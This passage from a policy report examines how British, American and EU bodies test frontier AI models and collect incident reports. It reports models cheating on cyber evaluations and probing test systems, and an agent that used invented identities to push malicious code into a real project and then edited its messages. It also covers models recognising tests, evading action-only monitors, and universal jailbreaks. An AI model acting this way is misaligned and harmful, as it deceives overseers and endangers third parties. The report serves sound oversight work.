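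In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some administration staff thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

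Members of both parties objected to the pause. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* to let CAISI publish where possible, because its findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August that CAISI had also reportedly stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had specifically asked for evaluations of both.

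The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but the halt was never complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after news of the pause. Khanna's letter also cites a July assessment by CAISI and AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI's findings on American models seem to have stayed private, though it is best placed to test those models.

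Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). If so, the department replaced a permanent director with a temporary one in April and still had no successor ready in July. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in early November.

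CAISI's technical work has held up better than its leadership or its public role. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it kept testing frontier models throughout, although the Associated Press says some staff have left. The quality of the work is harder to judge. Transformer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have sent its findings to other agencies in secret, but unless it publishes them, outsiders can't tell how much it has found.

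### Reporting to the White House

In October the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office. According to Reuters, which cites The Information, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, so the plan partly formalised an existing arrangement. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

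Critics of this arrangement fear that CAISI has lost its independence and that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. One of the two proposed supervisors had helped to order the June pause, which gives this fear some support.

Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. There is evidence for this too. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted their export in June, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found that this had little effect on the decision, which depended on a contest among the president's advisers. CAISI seems to have had little influence to lose by moving, even though it was part of the department that formally made the decision.

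Both readings can be right, because influence and independence are different. AISI has also moved closer to the head of government and gained influence as a result. But its letter warning Burnham became public, whereas CAISI sends its results to officials who can keep them secret. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, though, AISI published the letter because the prime minister asked it to. A prime minister who disliked the contents could presumably have kept it private.

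The informality is the worst part of the American arrangement. A formal transfer would at least make clear who can give CAISI instructions, and Congress could question that person. Informal access also depends on who holds office. Cairncross lost the post on 19 November, less than six weeks after news of the plan (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). CAISI's staff may have to start again with a successor who has other priorities.

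### Writing CAISI into law

Congress has been considering a statutory basis for the centre since 2024, when the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorise a similar body. Two proposals from 2026 go further.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| **Status in summer 2026** | Considered in committee in June | Not yet introduced |
| **Money for CAISI** | $20 million | $100 million |
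| **Location** | Stays in NIST, with a study of moving it | Leaves NIST but stays in the Commerce Department |
| **New role** | None; confirms its present work in law | Licenses and oversees private auditors |

The $20 million is the most that House rules allowed, because the committee that controls spending had set that ceiling. It would double CAISI's regular budget but still leave it with less than a quarter of AISI's. The $100 million is close to what Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, has said CAISI probably needs each year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It is only slightly more than Britain already spends, so it doesn't seem extravagant for the country where most of the leading developers are. But authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and a separate vote each year decides how much CAISI gets.

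The draft act lost most Democrats' support because it would also have overridden many state AI laws. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then take control. They have complained that the administration has been too deferential to technology companies at times, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. They may want a stronger CAISI, but they would need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

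A statute would make it harder to close CAISI and, as Transformer suggests, might help it attract staff. But a statute that only confirmed CAISI's present tasks would not have kept Burns in the job in 2026, nor stopped that year's pause in publication or informal reporting to the White House. To prevent the pause and the informal reporting, Congress would have to require CAISI to publish its findings, with a secret annex where necessary, and to report directly to a congressional committee. A fixed term for the director would help less than it once might have, because the Supreme Court ruled in June that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

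Government also needs capable staff to carry out the tasks that statutes assign. In 2023 California's legislature ordered a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use to make decisions. Siegel Singh recounts that officials polled the agencies in two emails and then reported none. The state was using one at the time to score unemployment claims for likely fraud.

### Moving the centre

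Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, State or War, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth and may dislike findings that slow an important industry.

The Energy Department has the best claim to house CAISI. It runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers, does classified AI research and already works with leading developers. CAISI is supposed to lead only unclassified evaluations, so the move would give it secure facilities and computing power that it could not afford on its own. The War Department has more expertise in military uses, but it wants to buy the same models that CAISI would be evaluating, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how badly those interests can conflict. The State Department has diplomatic expertise, which helps with international agreements but not with running tests.

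Any move would also take time. Staff would need new clearances, computer systems and agreements with developers, and some would leave. CAISI's worst problems in 2026 came from the White House, which has authority over every department, so moving CAISI would solve them only if it also got more money and a duty to publish.

### Licensing private auditors

A government can also let private firms do some of the testing. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to use one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations.

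Private auditors can pay market salaries, which avoids the government's worst hiring problem. Westminster Brief reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed a wider industry for checking AI systems as one of three parts of government policy, alongside AISI and regulation where people use AI. American developers have promised President Trump that they will work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The pledge is voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will check that developers keep it.

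Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so lenient auditors get more work. In September, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a neutral clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and mediate their assignment to companies. This would remove much of the incentive to be lenient, but the government would still need experts, because whoever grants the licences has to recognise a bad audit. A CAISI with $10 million a year and no permanent director would struggle to do that while also running its own tests. Auditors are therefore a good way to add to the capacity of a competent public body, but using them to replace one would be risky.

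### Powers for AISI

Britain is still debating whether AISI should have legal powers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory basis for AISI. The Commons committee that proposed a separate AI regulator would leave AISI as a research body.

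*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the clause becomes law, British testers would no longer depend entirely on developers' consent, at least in law. The government has not settled on a wider plan, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham's statement of 30 November put international agreement first and asked companies to be open with AISI.

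The case for giving AISI the power to inspect models is much stronger than the case for letting it block their release. Developers now show AISI unfinished models and discuss flaws with its staff partly because AISI can't punish them. If it could also block releases, companies' lawyers would probably sit in on those conversations. Its researchers would spend more time defending decisions in court and less time testing. A power to inspect would cause fewer of these problems, and it would still work if a developer became less cooperative.

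The case for giving AISI every power is that a separate regulator would need its own experts, who are already scarce in Britain. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. In February, regulators warned MPs that legal powers alone would not be enough and asked for more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). A new regulator would have the same problem unless AISI lent it staff. AISI should probably get a statutory footing, a right of access and a duty to publish, while a separate regulator decides whether to stop a release and has to give reasons for rejecting AISI's advice. This would also let AISI's scientists report bad news without having to decide the consequences for a company.

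### A checklist for judging a technical body

Outsiders can answer most of these questions from public documents, job advertisements and hearings.

1. **How many people can design and run a test of a frontier model?** Count them separately from policy, legal and communications staff. For the EU AI Office, the relevant number is much closer to 38 than to 145.
2. **How much of the budget recurs every year?** Leave out loans and one-off grants, and check that enough remains for computing power after salaries.
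3. **How long does it take to fill a senior technical post?** If the answer is more than about three months, good candidates will usually have taken another job.
4. **Does it have a permanent director, and who can remove that person?** CAISI fails this one. AISI has passed it only since August, after almost a year under an interim director.
5. **What could a new minister abolish without legislation?** For AISI and CAISI, the answer is nearly everything.
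6. **Who can stop it from publishing?** Look for a finding that embarrassed the government or a favoured company and still came out.
7. **Does anyone with legal power have to respond to its findings?** A decision-maker should have to give reasons for ignoring them. Neither AISI nor CAISI has this at present.
8. **How does it handle staff who came from developers?** It should publish its rules on shares, former employers and later jobs, and apply them to every company alike.
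9. **Can it keep working if half its experts leave in one year?** Written procedures, shared software and at least two people who know each important test make this more likely.
10. **Does the legislature question it regularly?** A committee should not have to wait two months for a meeting.

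## Getting access to models and testing them

A well-staffed technical body still needs access to the models, and most frontier models belong to a handful of companies. The body's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers first agree on access with the developer and choose what to test. They then try to bring out the model's full ability, compare the result with a baseline, report it, and pass it to someone who can decide what to do. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look harmless.

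### Agreeing access

An ordinary customer account is the least useful kind of access. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to help or just trained to decline. For a serious test, testers need a version with weaker safeguards, enough time, and a chance to check the final version before release.

CAISI gets some access to models through agreements with developers. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased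 models. That total is a poor guide to the quality of the evaluations, because a two-day check would count as much as a two-month study.

Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies, if the provider's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can demand access through an API (the software connection that paying customers use) or deeper access that includes source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

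| | Basis for access | Before release? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | Agreement with the developer | Yes | No early test |
| **CAISI** | Agreement with the developer | Yes | No early test |
| **US executive order of June 2026** | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No penalty, but possibly less government business |
| **EU AI Office** | Legal demand | Mostly after release | A fine |

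A legal right of access doesn't guarantee a good test. The AI Act mainly covers models already on the EU market, so the Office doesn't routinely get access to models before release. A reluctant provider can also hand over only what the law requires and leave the testers to work out the rest, which is slow work for a safety team of 38. Testers who rely on voluntary access often learn more, but they can lose that access overnight, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1. The best arrangement is probably voluntary cooperation backed by a legal right that testers seldom have to use.

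### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of standard tests for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order expressly creates no power to license models or approve their release.

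The executive order gives the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models and sets no minimum. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and another would have made the process mandatory. METR's ordinary tests would fit into 30 days, but its 11-week study at Anthropic would not. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that some models could escape review if large developers decline to take part or the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

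Developers have some reason to cooperate. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* suggests that this pressure could turn the framework into an industry standard without the transparency or procedural protections of ordinary regulation.

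The administration finished the framework in August but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It had still not published the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

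The framework reportedly excludes open models. This is an odd choice, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters most for these models.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It's common for one agency to do both, but drug companies, for example, can read their regulator's standards and challenge its decisions in court. A developer that can't see the NSA's benchmark will struggle to tell whether a surprising decision is due to the model or a faulty test.

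The federation would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while agencies would keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money, but they work under contract to the Department of War, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of developers than of the agency whose work they were checking.

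There are good security reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to assess and improve their own systems. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, and a model can then score well by remembering the answers. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

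The government can do all this without hiding the procedure. In August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They suggested a public answer with a classified annex. That seems right, because knowing how appeals work wouldn't help an attacker.

### Choosing what to test

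The US order covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen. CAISI's remit is wider and includes biological and chemical weapons.

In autumn 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas these questions have both innocent and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use.

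This kind of test is more realistic than asking a model how to make a nerve agent and recording that it refused. But it still tests only knowledge, and a correct answer on paper doesn't show that a novice could do the work in a laboratory.

A test also has to be hard enough to distinguish one model from another. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026 two models were completing nearly all the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber test suites, so the suite could no longer measure their limits well. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder test called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time AISI's testers used the test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026).

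In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A team takes roughly that long to build one hard test, so a testing body has to start on the next test well before models have beaten the current one. Starting that early is difficult to justify to a finance ministry.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

Testers try to bring out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. They give the model suitable software tools, remove its safeguards, let it work for a long time and run each task more than once. In a weak test, the model gets one quick attempt, and testers mistake a refusal or a failure caused by a clumsy set-up for a lack of ability.

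Test results depend heavily on how much computing a model is allowed to use. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on each simulated attack, and the best one was still improving when it reached that limit. A tester with a tenth of that budget could in good faith report that a model is much weaker than a rich attacker could later find it to be.

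Models can also score too high by cheating. AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each. All five broke the rules in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models searched for answers online, probed the software that ran the test and attacked computers unrelated to the task. One tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems after testers accidentally gave it an unsolvable task.

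A score is hard to trust if nobody has checked how the model got it, and asking the model whether it cheated is little help. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted to wrongdoing and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another language model to flag suspicious runs, which people then review. This monitor probably missed some cases, so the true rates of cheating may be higher.

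### Comparing with a baseline

A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. For hacking, testers can compare a model's results with those of earlier models or with the time a human expert would need. For chemical and biological weapons, it is more useful to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine, because the danger comes from the extra help the model gives.

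The comparison also has to be fair. If the new model gets ten times as many tokens as the old one, part of its improvement comes from the larger budget. AISI's chart of results from its main simulated attack marks where the number of attempts drops for several models, and two of the oldest models never had more than 10 million tokens.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems on the same tests because it had early access to the model and had tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

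In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI groups these tasks into four levels of difficulty. It averaged Mythos Preview's results over five runs, allowing up to 2.5 million tokens for the two easier levels and 50 million for the two harder ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

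These tasks test single skills, while a real attack requires dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

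Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in which the target is an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that system, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May AISI published new results in which Mythos Preview completed both simulations. By December, OpenAI's newest models had beaten a harder one.

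| Simulated attack | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

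With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so some of the apparent improvement between April and May could be luck. The result on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss, since no model had completed it before.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, a narrower claim than appeared in many headlines. The simulated networks had no human defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

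Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's figures partly support them, because in May GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones. But this argument is about whether Mythos Preview was unique, and a second model with similar abilities makes the danger larger.

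Other British bodies used AISI's findings mainly to give advice. AISI directed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a basic security scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the two bodies published joint guidance on how defenders could prepare for and use frontier AI. The NCSC then advised AISI on its harder simulations. Defence science agencies also work with AISI to follow developments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

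After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to disconnect services that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours and practise recovering from attacks. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026). Haigh also cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Giving such advice is a sensible use of a test result, although any organisation can ignore it.

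### The danger of realistic tests

AISI tries to give models what a real attacker would have, including internet access. In July 2026, AI agents with this access, which act on their own over many steps, targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single cyber challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

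In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several online identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly pointed this out, it edited its earlier messages. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the tests had been running for three days.

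AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was clearly right, but it reduced Britain's testing for two months while models were improving quickly. The new controls may also make the tests less realistic. A body that runs dangerous tests has to budget for security much like a laboratory handling dangerous viruses.

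### Models that recognise tests

Researchers at AISI later recreated the July test in a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, with poor justification, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models did similar things.

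This complicates every test of behaviour. If a model does something harmful in a simulation, its developer can reply that the model knew nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat the behaviour as important evidence. The July incident strongly supports this recommendation, because the model wrongly believed it was in a simulation.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned in December that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can learn to recognise the tests and adjust their answers. Tests can also understate how well a model behaves. OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. OpenAI's answer is to make tests more realistic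 and combine them with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour.

Testers often read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, partly to find out whether it has recognised the test, but this is becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. During AISI's tests of unreleased models, they tracked the properties that make this possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they expected.

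AISI reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to do so. When testers told recent models to escape in weak simulated environments, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI has found no other method that can fully replace reading the reasoning. The same test, if it relies on reading the reasoning, may therefore miss more in 2027 than it did in 2025.

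Testing before release can also come too late. Inc. Russia (2026), citing AISI's November letter to the prime minister, reports that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. If a model helps to build its successor or escapes from the company's computers, the danger arises before the 30-day window in the US order opens.

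### Reporting the result

A useful report states the model's version, the state of its safeguards, the tools and budget the model had, the number of attempts, and what the test could not measure. AISI's report on Mythos Preview includes most of these details. Reports that give only one score or declare the model safe are weak.

A testing body should share some details only with the developer, especially instructions for getting around safeguards. But it can publish how strong the safeguards are without explaining how to defeat them. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave two findings that are valuable to the public but give attackers almost no help. AISI could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, and the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety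 rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

The US government crash-tests cars and shares the results with buyers, as the Associated Press points out. Buyers of AI have less information now that CAISI has largely stopped publishing. Even if a model goes through the new federal process, customers won't know which tests were run or what counted as a pass.

### What a passed test shows

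People say that a model has passed a safety test in at least three different situations, and the word means something different in each.

| Subject of the test | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | The model failed at the tasks with the tools, budget and attempts it had | Whether it would succeed with more money, better tools or a different task |
| Safeguards | The testers found no way around them in the time available | Whether a more patient attacker would, or whether the developer changed them later |
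| Behaviour | The model behaved acceptably in the situations the testers created | Whether it recognised the test, and how it behaves elsewhere |

Repeated failure at one task is also weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row. That success rate would not deter an attacker who can run the same model a thousand times.

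Testers learn much more from a model's success at a dangerous task than from its failure. Once they have ruled out cheating, a single full success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. Evaluations are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and a government should be wary of any policy that lets testers stop looking for dangers once a model passes.

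### Turning the result into a decision

Officials should agree before a test what they will do about each likely result. Otherwise they will be arguing about what a bad score means while the developer prepares to release the model. The US order does part of this, since a high enough score can lead to early government access and a limited first release. But the order gives nobody the power to stop a release, however high the score.

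GPT-5.5 shows what can happen when testers find a problem but can't compel a fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that before the model's release in spring 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours of attacking its safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI couldn't test the final version properly, and OpenAI released the model to the public.

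AISI's test was clearly worth doing, because it exposed a serious flaw that OpenAI then tried to fix. The new safeguards may well have worked, and OpenAI could also ban suspicious accounts. But the public had only the company's assurance that the fix was good enough.

A body without powers can tell the developer privately, warn the people at risk, publish, or persuade someone who does have powers. Each of these has limits:

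- **Telling the developer** works when the fix is cheap and the company wants it. It works less well if the fix would delay a profitable release.
- **Warning the people at risk** suits cyberattacks, because companies can repair their software. There is no comparable repair that the public can make against a new pathogen.
- **Publishing** puts pressure on the developer, but it may also help attackers, and an offended company could refuse access next time.
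- **Persuading someone with powers** depends on whether that person listens. CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the June export restrictions, as Transformer reported.

The EU AI Office is in a stronger position. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

AISI doesn't want to impose requirements. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help the industry agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards. This should keep developers cooperative, but AISI could still ask for more in its voluntary agreements. It could ask developers to let it retest the final version after a serious finding, and to explain in writing, before release, any problem they have decided not to fix. Neither request would need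 a new law, and a retest would have addressed the main gap in the GPT-5.5 case.

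## Monitoring AI progress and receiving incident reports

An evaluation covers one model at one point in time. Between evaluations, developers build new models, customers find new uses for old ones, and some systems fail. To notice these changes and failures, a government has to keep measuring the same things, and it needs people outside government to report what it can't measure.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early and detailed case for continuous monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They pointed out that governments already tracked inflation and road traffic continuously, but learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which was slow. They cited a NIST study of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found that many worked better for some groups than for others. They wanted such testing to be continuous, and they wanted governments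 to count research papers, track benchmark scores and estimate how much computing power each advance had needed.

The proposal did not include access to company secrets, and a government tester would have seen only what an ordinary customer could see. This limit was reasonable when researchers published much of their important work, but it is now the most outdated part of the proposal.

Governments have since built some of what Whittlestone and Clark wanted, including AISI and CAISI. The two also thought governments should own the core data and tools, so that public servants would learn to use them, but METR now does much of the continuous measurement. In August 2026, METR said in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is seven times CAISI's regular yearly budget, though METR may spend it over several years.

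Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did too little, companies would pay for measurement that suited their own interests, and harmful uses of AI would surprise politicians, who would respond with hurried laws. The first prediction has only partly come true, since METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. The second prediction looks more accurate. In late November, after months of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers, California's governor said he wanted a new AI safety law within 30 days, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

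### What to watch

| Indicator | Who has the best information | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Developers, and testers with early access | Released models can be months behind internal ones |
| Computing power | Developers, cloud companies and chip makers | It doesn't show what anyone uses the computers for |
| AI's share of AI research | Developers | Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them |
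| Misuse | Developers, police and security agencies | Open models leave no central record of use |
| Incidents | Developers and victims | Nobody can report what nobody has noticed |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes requiring developers to report at least their models' capabilities, their incidents and their hardware stockpiles. It argues that governments should have this information before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. It also warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so officials need more than test scores.

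Computing power is probably the easiest of the five to count, because chips are physical objects and few companies own large numbers of them. But officials who track only computing power can miss important changes. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Knowing what the computers are used for would be more useful, and a panel advising California's governor has proposed that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

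Misuse is hard to tell apart from an accident. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model it ran on. It suspected a commercial model with disabled safeguards or an open model, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). Both possibilities suggested a human attacker. The agents came from a test at OpenAI, and only OpenAI had the records to show this. A government that collects reports from victims but not from developers could easily spend weeks looking for a human attacker after an accident.

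### Who has to report what

Four laws now require developers of the most capable models to report to a government or submit to an audit, or soon will.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must provide | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code |
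| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Access for a yearly audit | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 |

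The EU's code is voluntary. Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's limit for a first violation is also $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum is $300 million, while California's maximum per violation is less than an hour's revenue. Such a company would comply with the state laws mainly to protect its reputation or because it thinks reporting is right.

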